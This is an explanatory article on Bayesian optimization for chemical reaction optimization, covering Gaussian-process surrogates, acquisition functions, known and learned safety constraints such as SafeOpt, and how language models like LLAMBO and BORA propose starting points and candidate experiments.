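# Language models as candidate generators in constrained Bayesian optimization for chemistry

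## What is Bayesian optimization, and why add a language model to it?

Bayesian optimization (BO) is a method for choosing experiments one at a time when each is expensive, slow or uses a lot of material. After each result, it updates a statistical model of the system and uses the model's predictions and their uncertainty to pick the next experiment. Chemists use it mainly to find the reaction conditions, such as temperature, solvent and catalyst, that give the best yield. Since 2023, researchers have been combining it with large language models, programs trained on huge amounts of text that can propose conditions based on the chemistry in that text. The optimizer usually then selects which of the proposed conditions to test.

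The method is much older than its use in chemistry. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization* (Frazier, 2018) traces it to work by Kushner in 1964 and by Žilinskas and Močkus in the 1970s. *Bayesian optimization for chemical reactions* (Desimpel, Dorbec and colleagues, 2026), a review of the laboratory work, reports that reaction chemists took it up around 2018 and that its use grew alongside that of automated flow reactors. Frazier describes the typical problem as having at most about 20 variables, a limit of a few hundred evaluations, and no known formula for the outcome. Reaction optimization often fits this description, except that the limit may be a few dozen evaluations.

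### The loop

A campaign begins with the chemist declaring a search space, the explicit set of experiments that the optimizer may consider. For a continuous variable such as temperature this is a range. For reagents it is a list. Sin, Chau and colleagues (2025), in *Highly parallel optimisation of chemical reactions through automation and machine intelligence*, worked this way on a nickel-catalysed Suzuki reaction, which joins two carbon fragments: the combinations of reagents, solvents and temperatures that a chemist considered plausible came to 88,000. Since their method works from an explicit set of combinations, software can strike out bad ones before the campaign starts, such as a temperature above the solvent's boiling point, or sodium hydride in the solvent DMSO, which is unsafe. (Other limits show themselves only when the experiment runs.)

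Next, chemists run a few initial experiments. The statistical model isn't used to choose them because there are no data yet to base a prediction on, so chemists usually spread them out. Desimpel and colleagues found that chemists mostly use Latin hypercube sampling, which cuts each variable's range into equal slices and places one experiment in each slice. Sin and colleagues used a Sobol sequence, which is another way to get even coverage.

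From here on the steps repeat:

1. Fit a surrogate, the statistical model that stands in for experiments not yet run, to all results so far.
2. Use it to compute an acquisition function, a score for every experiment in the search space.
3. Run the experiment with the highest score, or a batch of high-scoring ones.
4. Add the results to the data and go back to the first step.

Chemists have no general rule for when to stop a campaign. In practice, they stop when the budget or starting material runs out, the yield is good enough, or nothing has improved for a while.

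### What the surrogate predicts

The surrogate is nearly always a Gaussian process (GP). It has two ingredients. One is a prior mean $m(x)$, the outcome one would expect at conditions $x$ before any measurement, which is often just a constant. The other is a kernel $k(x,x')$, which states how strongly the outcomes at two sets of conditions vary together. For most kernels, the closer the conditions, the stronger the link. Given experiments at conditions $X$ with results $y$, the GP predicts the outcome at an untested $x$ as a normal distribution with mean

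$$\mu(x) = m(x) + k(x,X)\,(K+\sigma_n^2 I)^{-1}\,(y-m)$$

and variance

$$\sigma^2(x) = k(x,x) - k(x,X)\,(K+\sigma_n^2 I)^{-1}\,k(X,x).$$

Here $K$ holds the kernel values between all pairs of past experiments, $m$ without an argument is the prior mean at those experiments, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\sigma_n^2$ is the variance of the measurement noise. The predicted mean starts at the prior mean and moves toward the measured results, while the variance starts at its prior value and shrinks. Both change more when the past experiments are similar to the one being predicted.

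Suppose the prior mean is a 40% yield with a standard deviation of 20 points, the measurement noise has a standard deviation of 5 points, and the only experiment so far gave 70%. For conditions whose yield has a correlation of 0.9 with that result, the formulas give a prediction of 65.4% with a standard deviation of 9.8 points. At a correlation of 0.1, they give 42.8% and 19.9 points, almost the same as the prior. Predictions far from the data therefore depend mostly on the prior mean. Wakabayashi and Otsuka (2026) point out in *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* that this effect can be especially strong early in a campaign, when nearly all conditions are far from the data. They explain that a higher constant prior mean makes unexplored regions look promising, while a lower one keeps the search near conditions already tested.

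The variance formula does not include the results $y$, so the uncertainty at a point depends on where the past experiments lie and on the kernel. Surprising results can widen the uncertainty only indirectly, when software refits the kernel's settings to the data. When there is little data, those settings are hard to estimate, and Wakabayashi and Otsuka warn that the uncertainty can then be too large or too small.

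### Choosing between three candidates

Acquisition functions turn the mean and the standard deviation into one score. The simplest to state is the upper confidence bound (UCB),

$$\mathrm{UCB}(x) = \mu(x) + \sqrt{\beta}\,\sigma(x),$$

which adds a weighted standard deviation to the predicted mean and so favors conditions that could plausibly turn out very well. Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, analyzed this rule in terms of regret, the gap between the best possible outcome and the outcome of the experiment actually run. They proved that, with a suitable weight and under stated assumptions about the unknown function, the average regret per experiment shrinks toward zero with high probability as the campaign goes on.

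Expected improvement (EI), the most common choice, is the average amount by which an experiment would beat the best result so far, $f^*$, where a failure to beat it counts as zero:

$$\mathrm{EI}(x) = (\mu(x)-f^*)\,\Phi(z) + \sigma(x)\,\varphi(z), \qquad z=\frac{\mu(x)-f^*}{\sigma(x)},$$

with $\Phi$ and $\varphi$ the cumulative distribution and the density of the standard normal distribution. Suppose the best yield so far is 70%, the weight in UCB is 2, and three candidates remain:

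| Candidate | Predicted yield (%) | Standard deviation | UCB | EI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, close to a good experiment | 73 | 2 | 77 | 3.06 |
| B, some way off | 66 | 10 | 86 | 2.30 |
| C, far from all data | 55 | 12 | 79 | 0.61 |

For A, $z$ is 1.5 and EI is 3 × 0.933 + 2 × 0.130 = 3.06. For B, $z$ is −0.4 and EI is −4 × 0.345 + 10 × 0.368 = 2.30. EI therefore selects A, which offers a small but likely gain, while UCB selects B, which is riskier but would reveal more about the reaction. If the weight in UCB is lowered from 2 to 0.5, UCB also selects A (74 against 71 and 61). Neither choice is wrong, and Desimpel and colleagues note that no acquisition function is best on every problem.

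EI and UCB measure the prospect of a better yield and don't account for danger. A mixture likely to burst the reactor would score well if its predicted yield were high. In this basic form of BO, the optimizer scores only candidates in the declared search space, so excluding such a mixture from that space keeps it out of the laboratory.

### Slow starts and long reagent lists

The first weakness of the method is that its early experiments are close to blind if the GP starts from a constant prior mean. In *Bayesian reaction optimization as a tool for chemical synthesis*, Shields, Stevens and colleagues (2021) had chemists and engineers compete with BO in an online game to optimize a palladium-catalysed reaction. According to Desimpel and colleagues, the 50 experts made significantly better first choices than the algorithm, which started at random, but the algorithm overtook their average within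 three batches of five experiments. Overall, BO was more efficient and consistent. But fifteen experiments can be most of a campaign for somebody working by hand, and ordinary chemical knowledge could have given the algorithm a better start.

A simulation gives a second estimate of how many experiments a random start wastes. *ActMOF* (2026), which concerns the synthesis of metal-organic frameworks (porous crystals built from metals and organic linkers), compared random starts with a warm start, which uses suggested experiments as the first data. The warm start saved roughly the first 10 to 15 iterations. After 12 experiments, at most 35% of the randomly started runs had reached the top 1% of conditions. All of the warm-started runs had, because their starting conditions were already in that top 1%. Random picks from just below the top 0.1% worked almost as well as the suggested conditions,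 so the benefit came from starting with good conditions, whatever their source.

Desimpel and colleagues are not very concerned about this, because Bayesian optimization keeps sampling uncertain regions and can recover from a poor start. Their point is fair when the budget allows for that recovery.

The second weakness concerns reagents. The number of combinations grows quickly. A published Suzuki dataset with four electrophiles, three nucleophiles, seven bases, eleven ligands and four solvents has 3,696 entries, and one more solvent would add 924. A kernel also needs a distance between any two entries, which reagent names don't provide. The common fix, one-hot encoding, replaces each name with a row of zeros and a single 1. This makes all solvents equally distant from each other, so tetrahydrofuran is no nearer to its close relative 2-methyltetrahydrofuran than to water. The surrogate can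 then learn chemistry only from the campaign's own results.

Chemists can instead describe each molecule by computed properties. MacKnight, Regio and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained knowledge elevates large language models beyond traditional chemical reaction optimizers*, observe that selecting good descriptors takes deep expertise and that descriptors can even hinder the search. Desimpel and colleagues report cases in which descriptors did only slightly better than one-hot encoding, or worse. Because one-hot encoding has performed well in practice, the choice of encoding is a weaker reason to add chemical knowledge than the slow start is. Ordinary BO also has no easy way to take in such knowledge. Hur and Lee (2026), in *Compressing the Validation Bottleneck*, note that it usually enters only indirectly, through fixed bounds, hand-designed variables and hand-picked search spaces.

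### What a language model brings, and what it lacks

A language model has learned a great deal from published chemistry, and a chemist can draw on that knowledge by describing the problem in plain language. MacKnight and colleagues let language models choose the experiments on published reaction datasets. The strongest models matched or beat BO on all five single-objective datasets, and their advantage was larger when good conditions made up less than 5% of the search space. They recommend BO for continuous variables, competing objectives or unfamiliar chemistry. Some of the benefit of using a language model seems to come from the problem description. *Reproducibility Study of Large Language Model Bayesian Optimization* (2025), which tuned machine-learning models rather than reactions, found that starting points from a language model gave lower regret than random, Sobol or Latin hypercube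 starts, and that the fullest problem description gave the best starting points.

The first thing a language model lacks is calibrated uncertainty. A forecaster is calibrated if events given a 90% chance happen about 90% of the time. An acquisition function needs a calibrated uncertainty for every candidate, and a fluent paragraph in favor of a ligand does not contain one. But Ramos, Porosoff and Michtavy (2023), in *Bayesian Optimization of Catalysts With In-Context Learning*, devised prompts that made unmodified GPT models return predictions with uncertainties. They also found that a plain GP performed strongly on text embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a language model converts text. Ranković and Schwaller (2025), in *GOLLuM*, still describe optimization under uncertainty as a challenge for language models, and train the model and a GP jointly to get the benefits of both.

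This lack shows when a language model runs the search alone. *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch* (2026) compared three methods on simulated versions of four named reactions, each with six variables. Ax, a standard BO package, got close to the best yield, but slowly. LLAMBO, which relies on a language model, started well but stalled far below the optimum. A combination of language model and GP started and finished well. The yields came from formulas modeled on well-known reactions, so the comparison probably overstates how well a system trained on text about those reactions performs. According to *La Agente Óptima* (Möller, Bai and colleagues, 2026), Gupta and colleagues (2025) replaced the measured outcomes with shuffled ones and found that the performance of language-model agents hardly changed. The agents were apparently relying on what they had learned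 in training and making little use of the experimental results. An explicit acquisition step recovered the lost performance.

A language model also lacks a fixed set of possible outputs. BO can return only members of the declared search space, whereas a language model returns text that may name an unlisted reagent, a temperature above the permitted range or a compound that does not exist. Software can catch all of these if someone has written the checks and every suggestion passes through them.

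### From embeddings to agents

The first combinations of BO and language models gave the language model a small role. In 2023, *BoChemian* used it only to turn written procedures for Buchwald–Hartwig reactions, which form carbon–nitrogen bonds, into embeddings for BO, avoiding the shortcomings of one-hot encoding. *Dynamic large language model representations for multi-objective chemical reaction optimisation*, presented in 2026, makes such embeddings trainable during the search. Other designs give the model a larger role. According to Hur and Lee's survey, LLAMBO (2024) uses it to supply starting points and candidates, ChemBOMAS (2025) uses it to divide up the search space before the loop begins, and LGBO (2026) uses its preferences to shift the GP's predictions in every round.

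By September 2026 the language model could run the campaign. In La Agente Óptima, the system of Möller and colleagues, a user states a goal in ordinary language, and an agent writes the optimization program, starts it, monitors it and repairs it. In five days on a flow-chemistry robot, the agent raised a yield from 30% to 59% over 23 experiments. In another campaign, it reduced the contact angle of liquid droplets from 71.4° to 67.8°, missing the target of 65° ± 1°, and concluded that the target probably could not be reached with the available reagents. It is hard to say how much of this to credit to the language model. Kumar, Kumar and Lagun (2026), in *Large language models transform organic synthesis from reaction prediction to automation*, argue that such results should be credited to the whole system unless tests with parts removed show otherwise.

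The same caution applies to safety. A language model that only converts text into numbers does not change which experiments are permitted. The agent in La Agente Óptima sets up the campaign, can revise it midway, and can propose experiments directly. The maximization step restricts only the experiments that pass through it, and only to the search space that a person or a model has defined. If a language model suggests experiments and the optimizer selects among them, do the optimizer's limits still hold?

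## What limits can a constrained optimizer enforce, and how firm are they?

Some of the limits a constrained optimizer can enforce are much firmer than others. Software can enforce a temperature range with certainty, but a prediction that a mixture will stay cool is a statistical estimate and can be wrong. The search space and all its constraints make up the safety envelope, which determines which experiments may run. The envelope's reliability when a language model proposes candidates depends first on its reliability without one.

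In a hypothetical example, a chemist runs an exothermic reaction in a flow reactor, a heated tube through which pumps push the dissolved reagents. The reaction releases 150 kJ per mole, and the solution has a volumetric heat capacity of 1.8 kJ/(L·K). The chemist lets the optimizer vary the inlet temperature from 25 to 100 °C and the concentration from 0.2 to 2 mol/L. We assume that the mixture starts to decompose dangerously at 200 °C.

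### Ranges and reagent lists

The chemist's two ranges are the firmest kind of limit. The optimizer scores only candidates in the declared search space, so it cannot return an inlet temperature of 120 °C or an unlisted solvent. A badly fitted surrogate or a misleading result does not weaken this limit, because it involves no statistics. The limit holds only if the software searches only the declared space, the units are right and the equipment delivers the specified conditions.

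But a range limits only the settings, and the reaction can heat the tube well beyond them. If all the reagent reacts and no heat escapes, the temperature goes up by the adiabatic rise,

$$\Delta T_{\mathrm{ad}} = \frac{\Delta H\, c}{C_V},$$

where $\Delta H$ is the heat released per mole, $c$ the concentration and $C_V$ the volumetric heat capacity. At 1 mol/L this gives 150 / 1.8, or about 83 K. At 2 mol/L it gives about 167 K. Adding the rise to the inlet temperature gives the highest temperature that the reaction could reach:

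| Inlet temperature | 1 mol/L | 2 mol/L |
|---|---|---|
| 25 °C | 108 °C | 192 °C |
| 100 °C | 183 °C | 267 °C |

The solution can be concentrated if it enters cold, or enter hot if it is dilute, but combining the highest concentration and inlet temperature in their ranges exceeds the decomposition limit by 67 K.

The chemist could remove that corner by shrinking a range, but this would also remove many acceptable combinations. Only about 20% of the original search space breaks the limit. Capping the concentration at 1.2 mol/L makes every remaining combination acceptable but removes 44% of the space. Capping the inlet temperature at 33 °C instead removes 89%.

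### Rules about combinations

A better solution is to state the limit as a rule about both variables together:

$$T_{\mathrm{in}} + 83.3\,c \le 200,$$

with the temperature in °C and the concentration in mol/L. This is a known constraint, since software can check it before anybody runs the experiment. Hickman, Aldeghi and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian optimization with known experimental and design constraints for chemistry applications*, point out that most BO software of the time could not accept such rules. It treated every combination of the declared ranges and lists as available. A temperature range of 10 to 100 °C would then apply to every solvent, although tetrahydrofuran boils at 66 °C.

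An extended version of the optimizer Gryffin lets the user supply a function that labels any combination as feasible or infeasible. Gryffin draws random combinations, discards the infeasible ones, and then improves the acquisition score of the rest in small steps. It stops improving a candidate as soon as a step would leave the feasible region. An alternative version uses a genetic algorithm, which mutates and recombines candidates and moves any infeasible offspring back to the edge of the feasible region.

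Hickman and colleagues tested this on eight mathematical functions with differently shaped constraints, repeating each optimization 100 times. Every strategy they compared, including random search, satisfied the constraints. So the feasibility check, not the surrogate, ensures that candidates satisfy the constraints, and it would do the same for candidates from any other source that go through it.

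Their first chemical application was the attachment of small organic groups to C60, the football-shaped carbon molecule, in a flow reactor. The temperature could vary from 100 to 150 °C and each of the two reagent flows from 0 to 200 µL/min. The total flow had to stay between 10 and 310 µL/min, and neither flow could be more than twice the other. Here too, the individual ranges could not enforce all the limits, because both pumps at full speed would deliver 400 µL/min. A neural network trained on data from a real reactor simulated the experiments. Gryffin obeyed all the flow limits and was faster than the other strategies at finding cheap conditions that kept the combined yield of the two desired products above 90%.

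The second application was a search for battery molecules among 1,408 candidates. Hickman and colleagues admitted only molecules with a synthetic accessibility score above 0.9, which left 959. The score is a prediction of whether a route-planning program would find a way to make the molecule. The optimizer enforced the cutoff perfectly, but a molecule could pass it and still be very hard to make.

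Every known constraint is only as reliable as the knowledge behind it. Suppose a side reaction in the flow reactor raises the heat released from 150 to 200 kJ/mol. An inlet temperature of 100 °C with a concentration of 1.2 mol/L is exactly at the permitted limit, but the mixture could now reach 233 °C. A chemist would therefore set the rule's temperature limit well below 200 °C.

In continuous spaces, Gryffin accepts only inequality constraints, so a user who needs two volumes to add up to a fixed total has to remove one of them as a variable. It also becomes slow if less than about 1% of the search space is feasible, because it discards nearly everything it draws. Some constraints apply to a whole batch of experiments. *Process-constrained batch Bayesian approaches for yield optimization in multi-reactor systems*, a 2024 catalysis paper, deals with parallel reactors that all receive the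 same reactant flow. Software that checked experiments one at a time would miss violations of this constraint, since each experiment could be feasible alone while the batch required several different flows.

A constraint is the place to declare a danger that the chemist already knows about. Gelbart, Snoek and Adams (2014), in *Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Constraints*, mainly describe how to learn constraints from data, but they make an exception for reagent combinations known to explode. They want the user to declare these in advance rather than find the boundary through "trial and error explosions of our laboratory".

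### Running only what the model predicts to be safe

The adiabatic rule doesn't account for cooling. In a narrow, well-cooled tube, the real peak temperature is lower by an amount that depends on the flow rate, the mixing and the heat transfer through the wall. If the chemist can't calculate these effects, the rule excludes many experiments that would have stayed within the temperature limit. The alternative is to measure the peak temperature and treat its limit as an unknown constraint, which means that a violation can be detected only by running the experiment.

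Safe BO handles such a constraint by fitting a surrogate to the safety measurements and running only experiments in the safe set, those that the surrogate predicts with stated confidence to respect the limit. Let $g(x)$ be the safety margin, here 200 °C minus the peak temperature, and let $h$ be the lowest acceptable margin, here zero. An experiment is in the safe set if

$$\mu_g(x) - \beta\,\sigma_g(x) \ge h,$$

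where $\mu_g$ and $\sigma_g$ are the predicted mean and standard deviation of the margin. (Here $\beta$ multiplies the standard deviation directly, while the UCB formula uses its square root.) Suppose the surrogate predicts a margin of 30 K with a standard deviation of 8 K. With $\beta = 2$ the lower bound is 14 K and the experiment may run. With $\beta = 4$ it is −2 K and the experiment may not. The choice of $\beta$ therefore decides how cautious the optimizer is.

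The best-known method of this kind is SafeOpt, which Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*. The original version limits the same quantity it optimizes. *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2018) uses separate safety functions, each with its own GP and threshold. The reactor needs this separation because yield and peak temperature are different measurements.

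SafeOpt also uses a stricter rule to extend the safe set. It assumes a known Lipschitz constant $L$, the most that the margin can change per unit of distance between two experiments. If $x$ is already in the safe set and has the lower bound $\ell(x)$, another experiment $x'$ joins when

$$\ell(x) - L\,d(x,x') \ge h,$$

with $d$ the distance between them. If the lower bound is 30 K and the peak temperature can rise by at most 2 K per degree at the inlet, then inlet temperatures up to 15 °C higher are also safe. Sui and colleagues show that the simpler rule, which uses the lower bound at $x'$ itself, can be added to this one or replace it in practice.

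SafeOpt chooses among experiments in the safe set that might be the best or might let the set expand. It runs the one with the widest confidence interval, then updates the surrogate and the safe set.

The user must provide at least one experiment known to be safe, because the surrogate has no basis for predicting which experiments are safe before any data exist. For the reactor, the adiabatic formula can identify one. At 25 °C and 0.2 mol/L, the mixture can't get hotter than about 42 °C, even with no cooling.

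The starting point also limits where the search can go. SafeOpt moves outward in steps short enough to certify as safe, so it can't cross an unsafe region to reach a better safe one. *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2020) criticizes SafeOpt for this and gives an algorithm that avoids the problem but requires stronger assumptions about the initial safe experiments. Reagents are particularly difficult because one-hot encoding leaves no small step from one solvent to another, so a chemist would probably need a safe starting experiment in each solvent.

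### How good is the probability?

Sui and colleagues proved that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every experiment in a SafeOpt campaign respects the limit. The user chooses $\delta$, and the promise covers the whole campaign, which makes it much stronger than a separate 99% assurance for each experiment. It rests on these assumptions:

- All the initial experiments really are safe.
- The safety function is smooth in two senses. Its Lipschitz constant is known, and so is an upper bound $B$ on its norm, a number that measures how large and how jagged the function is relative to the chosen kernel.
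- The measurement noise averages zero and never exceeds a known size.

The proof also requires a suitable $\beta$, and the original formula for it is extremely conservative. After ten experiments with $\delta = 0.01$, the interval extends more than 300 standard deviations on either side of the mean, even assuming that the experiments can reveal very little about the function. With an interval that wide, almost no candidate outside the starting set would pass the test.

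Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, report that all the implementations they knew of chose $\beta$ for convenience, for example as a constant 2, 3 or 4, which discards the safety guarantee. They ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on a synthetic function, each time from a random safe start. With $\beta = 2$, 2,862 runs included at least one unsafe experiment.

They then computed $\beta$ from a tighter bound in more recent theory,

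$$\beta_t = B + \frac{R}{\sqrt{\lambda}}\sqrt{2\ln\!\left(\frac{1}{\delta}\det\!\left(I+\frac{1}{\lambda}K\right)\right)},$$

where $R$ describes the size of the noise, $\lambda$ is the noise variance assumed in the GP, and $K$ holds the kernel values between past experiments. With $\delta = 0.01$ and the true norm, none of the 10,000 runs broke the limit. With a norm of 2.5, well below the true value, 1,338 did, although $\delta$ allows for only about 100.

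The theorem is sound, but it requires the user to know $B$, and Fiedler and colleagues see no way at present to derive $B$ from realistic knowledge about an experiment. Guessing a very large $B$ doesn't solve the problem, because it can widen the intervals until the safe set stops growing. Their analysis also assumes a fixed and correct kernel, whereas BO software usually refits the kernel's settings as data arrive. SafeOpt with default settings is therefore cautious, but the theorem doesn't guarantee its safety.

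Their proposed remedy, LoSBO, takes the surrogate out of the safety decision. It certifies a new experiment $x'$ directly from a measured margin $y$ at $x$:

$$y - E - L\,d(x,x') \ge h,$$

where $E$ is the largest possible measurement error. If the measured margin is 30 K, the error is at most 2 K and $L$ is again 2 K per degree, inlet temperatures up to 14 °C higher are safe. The GP still chooses among the certified experiments, so a poor GP makes the search slower but can't make it unsafe. If $L$ and $E$ are correct, the guarantee is certain, with no $\delta$ at all.

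This is an improvement because a chemist can reason about a rate of change more easily than about a norm. But in an exothermic flow reactor close to thermal runaway, a small increase in inlet temperature can make the peak temperature jump, so an $L$ that is right for mild conditions can be far too low there. The chemist also cannot measure $L$ first, because, as Fiedler and colleagues note, the experiments needed to estimate it would already have to be safe.

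### Weighing danger against promise

The weakest kind of limit doesn't forbid anything. Gelbart and colleagues fit a surrogate to each unknown constraint, use it to estimate the probability that a candidate meets the constraint, and multiply the acquisition function by that probability:

$$a(x) = \mathrm{EI}(x) \times \Pr(\text{constraint met at } x).$$

With several constraints, an optimizer can multiply a candidate's acquisition score by the probability of meeting each constraint, which assumes that the constraints are independent. *Bayesian Optimization with Inequality Constraints* (Gardner et al., 2014) proposed this kind of weighting.

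For a GP surrogate of the safety margin, the probability is $\Phi(\mu_g/\sigma_g)$ when the lowest acceptable margin is zero. Two candidates for the flow reactor show what the weighting does:

| Candidate | Predicted margin (K) | Standard deviation (K) | Pr(met) | EI | EI × Pr | Lower bound at β = 2 (K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 2 | 8 | 0.60 | 5 | 3.00 | −14 |
| Cautious | 19 | 8 | 0.99 | 2 | 1.98 | 3 |

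The optimizer picks the risky candidate because 5 × 0.6 = 3.0 is greater than 2 × 0.99 = 1.98. It accepts a 40% chance of exceeding the decomposition limit for a larger expected gain in yield. The safe-set rule would have excluded this candidate and kept the cautious one. Weighting lowers the score of a dangerous experiment, but a high enough EI can offset this unless the estimated probability of staying within the limit is zero.

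Gelbart and colleagues' formulation requires the constraints to hold with high probability at the final solution, so the method is not designed to prevent violations during the search. Fiedler and colleagues likewise distinguish constrained BO, which accepts violations along the way, from safe BO, which aims to avoid them. If no candidate yet meets the required confidence, Gelbart's method ignores the yield and looks only for the candidate most likely to be feasible, though that candidate may still be quite unlikely to satisfy the constraints.

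A stricter version of the rule rejects any candidate whose probability of satisfying the constraint falls below a cutoff. Wakabayashi and Otsuka recommend a cutoff over weighting when invalid experiments are expensive, unsafe or hard to recover from. For a GP, the cutoff has the same form as the safe-set rule, and $\beta = 2$ corresponds to a cutoff of 97.7%. But the cutoff applies to each experiment separately, so even a reasonable one doesn't provide SafeOpt's guarantee for a whole campaign. If 20 experiments each have a 95% chance of being safe, and the chances are independent, the probability of at least one violation is 64%.

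Weighting is still the right choice for many chemical problems. *Anubis* (Hickman, Tom and colleagues, 2025) studies failures such as a synthesis that gives no product or a material too unstable to measure. The chemist learns only that the experiment failed, not how close it came to working. Anubis fits a GP classifier to these yes-or-no results and combines the classifier's predictions with the usual surrogate, either by weighting or by treating the predicted boundary as a constraint.

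The team compared such strategies with simpler ones, like recording each failure as the worst result so far. They tested both kinds on mathematical functions and two problems based on published studies: designing stable perovskites (a class of crystalline materials) and designing drug-like kinase inhibitors that chemists can make. Strategies that balanced risk produced more valid experiments on average and found the optimum at least as fast. When only a small part of the space was infeasible, the simple strategies could do just as well.

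The *Anubis* paper explicitly assumes that violations are "inconvenient rather than catastrophic", which holds for a failed synthesis but not for a burst reactor. Violations may also be frequent, because good conditions often lie close to the limit. *Boundary Exploration for Bayesian Optimization With Unknown Physical Constraints* reports that the best solution lay on the boundary between feasible and infeasible designs in all the real-world benchmark problems it analyzed. An optimizer seeking the best yield would then keep testing near that boundary.

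### How the methods have done in chemistry

Sui and colleagues tested SafeOpt on film ratings and on data from spinal stimulation in rats. Most of the evidence in chemistry comes from simulations. In one favorable result, *Safe model-based design of experiments using Gaussian processes* (2020) simulated a flow reactor 25 cm long and varied its flow rate and temperature. The assumed mechanism was deliberately wrong. It had A turning into B and then C but left out a direct reaction from A to C. The constraint still held in every experiment, although some came close to the limit.

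SafeOpt did worse in a second simulation. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023) optimized the temperature, between 140 and 200 °C, and the pH of a reaction over 50 rounds. It counted an experiment as unsafe if the selectivity fell below the yield, so "unsafe" here meant a poor product. SafeOpt met its violation target only when the measurements of the constraint were noisy enough, presumably because the noise widened its intervals and made it more conservative. The paper's own method, which adjusts how conservative it is according to the violations it observes, met the target at every noise level. But that target allows some violations, so the method is better suited to maintaining product quality than to preventing explosions.

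The difference between safe BO and ordinary constrained BO is clearest in the Williams–Otto reactor, a standard simulated chemical process. According to *ECCBO* (2024), earlier tests on the reactor found that constrained BO, unlike safe BO, often chose settings far beyond the safe limits and kept the process there until the next update. ECCBO uses a feedback controller to enforce the limit, adjusting the process continuously while BO chooses the targets. In one simulation, it reached the best permitted concentration, 0.12 kg/kg, without choosing an infeasible target, but the process briefly violated the limit ten hours in, while it was still settling.

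Constrained BO has also been used in the laboratory. Wakabayashi and Otsuka describe a campaign on thin silicon films that maximized the growth rate while keeping five measures of film quality within acceptable ranges. They also mention the production of polymer particles by electrospray, where the optimizer had to learn which conditions were feasible. A violation in either case would ruin only a film or a batch of particles, so these demonstrations, though useful, are weak evidence that constrained BO can keep a hazardous reaction under control.

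### Hazards that nobody declared or measured

All four kinds of limit depend on information that somebody supplies. A person has to write down a range or a rule, and an instrument has to measure the right quantity for a learned constraint. If the reaction in the flow reactor also gives off gas, the pressure may rise while the temperature stays well within its limit. An optimizer with only temperature data would keep classifying those conditions as safe, and more temperature data would increase its confidence.

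A measurement can also miss the hazard it is meant to detect. A thermometer at the outlet may not register a hot spot halfway along the tube, and a reading taken after the reactor has settled misses any earlier peak, like the one in the ECCBO simulation. The surrogate would then learn the wrong safety function, and SafeOpt's proof would apply to that function rather than to the real hazard.

No choice of $\beta$, kernel or acquisition function can fix this. The chemist has to look for such hazards before the campaign by asking what else the mixture could do and what the instruments would fail to detect. Equipment that works independently of the optimizer can also provide some protection. For example, a pressure relief valve opens at its set pressure whether or not the model includes pressure.

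## How does a language model supply starting points and candidates?

A language model can write out a complete experiment in seconds, with every reagent, amount and temperature. Some systems that combine a language model with an optimizer treat this experiment as one candidate among several and use an acquisition function to determine whether to run it. Others have the model choose from a list that the optimizer has prepared, or send the model's experiment straight to the laboratory. In that last case, the optimizer can't apply its limits, because the experiment never passes through it.

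Unlike later experiments, the first ones are chosen without a surrogate to score them. A language model can suggest starting points outside the declared ranges, which a Latin hypercube or a Sobol sequence can't do, so only a separate check can keep a bad one out.

### LLAMBO

Tennison Liu and colleagues introduced LLAMBO in 2024 to tune the settings of machine-learning models, where a bad suggestion wastes only computing time. It keeps the structure of BO but uses a language model for most of the steps. For the warm start, the prompt describes the problem, the language model proposes a set of configurations, and the program evaluates all of them.

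In later rounds, LLAMBO sets a target score and asks the model for settings that would reach it. Applied to a reaction yield, the target is

$$y' = y_{\text{best}} + \alpha\,(y_{\text{best}} - y_{\text{worst}}),$$

where the user chooses $\alpha$. Suppose the yields so far range from 20% to 70%. With $\alpha = 0.1$ the target is 75%, so the prompt lists the past experiments with their results and asks for conditions that would give 75%. Repeated requests produce a list of candidates. A larger $\alpha$ asks for a bigger improvement and takes the model further from anything in the data, while a negative one asks for a result within the range already seen.

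A surrogate then predicts the outcome of each candidate, and the program runs the one with the highest expected improvement. In the original LLAMBO, the surrogate is the same language model. The program prompts it several times with the past results and a candidate, then uses the average and spread of its predictions as the predicted mean and standard deviation. Some later comparisons use a GP instead, so results published as LLAMBO can come from two rather different algorithms.

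The choice of surrogate matters because the spread of a language model's answers shows how consistent they are, and consistent answers can be wrong. The model may also make little use of the data. According to Hur and Lee, Gupta and colleagues included LLAMBO among the agents they tested with shuffled outcomes. A GP would have responded to the shuffling.

With either surrogate, LLAMBO applies the acquisition function only to the short list of candidates that the language model supplied, whereas ordinary BO searches the whole declared space. LLAMBO therefore runs the best candidate on the list even if all of them are poor, and the formula for expected improvement does not exclude candidates outside the permitted ranges.

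### BORA

Cissé, Evangelopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Language-Based Bayesian Optimization Research Assistant (BORA)*, combined a GP with a language model that is used only at certain points. The user first fills in an experiment card, describing the goal and every variable in words and listing the ranges, step sizes and constraints. The card for their hydrogen-production task covers ten ingredients. It includes, for example, a note that the amino acid L-cysteine may improve charge separation and a 5 mL limit on the total volume of liquid.

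The model, GPT-4o-mini, uses the card to write five hypotheses about what will work, each with a rationale, a confidence level and one experiment to test it. These five experiments provide the first data. After that, BORA takes one of three actions at each step:

- **Optimizer alone.** The optimizer maximizes expected improvement, and the resulting experiment runs.
- **Model proposes.** The model receives all the data and its own earlier comments, revises its hypotheses and names new experiments. They run without an acquisition score, after a software check of the ranges and constraints.
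- **Model selects.** The optimizer prepares five candidates by maximizing the acquisition function, and the model picks two of them to run.

BORA chooses the action based on the GP's uncertainty and recent progress. Before the campaign, it fixes 5,000 random points in the search space. At each step, it averages the GP's standard deviation over these points and compares the average with the largest standard deviation seen so far at any of them. The optimizer works alone if progress has not stalled or the average is below 30% of that maximum. Otherwise, the language model selects from the optimizer's candidates when the average is between 30% and 50% of the maximum, and proposes experiments when it is above 50%.

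The experiments the language model suggests are therefore run when the surrogate has the least data on the search space. This is a sensible time to use outside knowledge about yield. But a constraint surrogate fitted to the same experiments would probably also predict poorly at this stage, so it would be least able to flag a dangerous suggestion.

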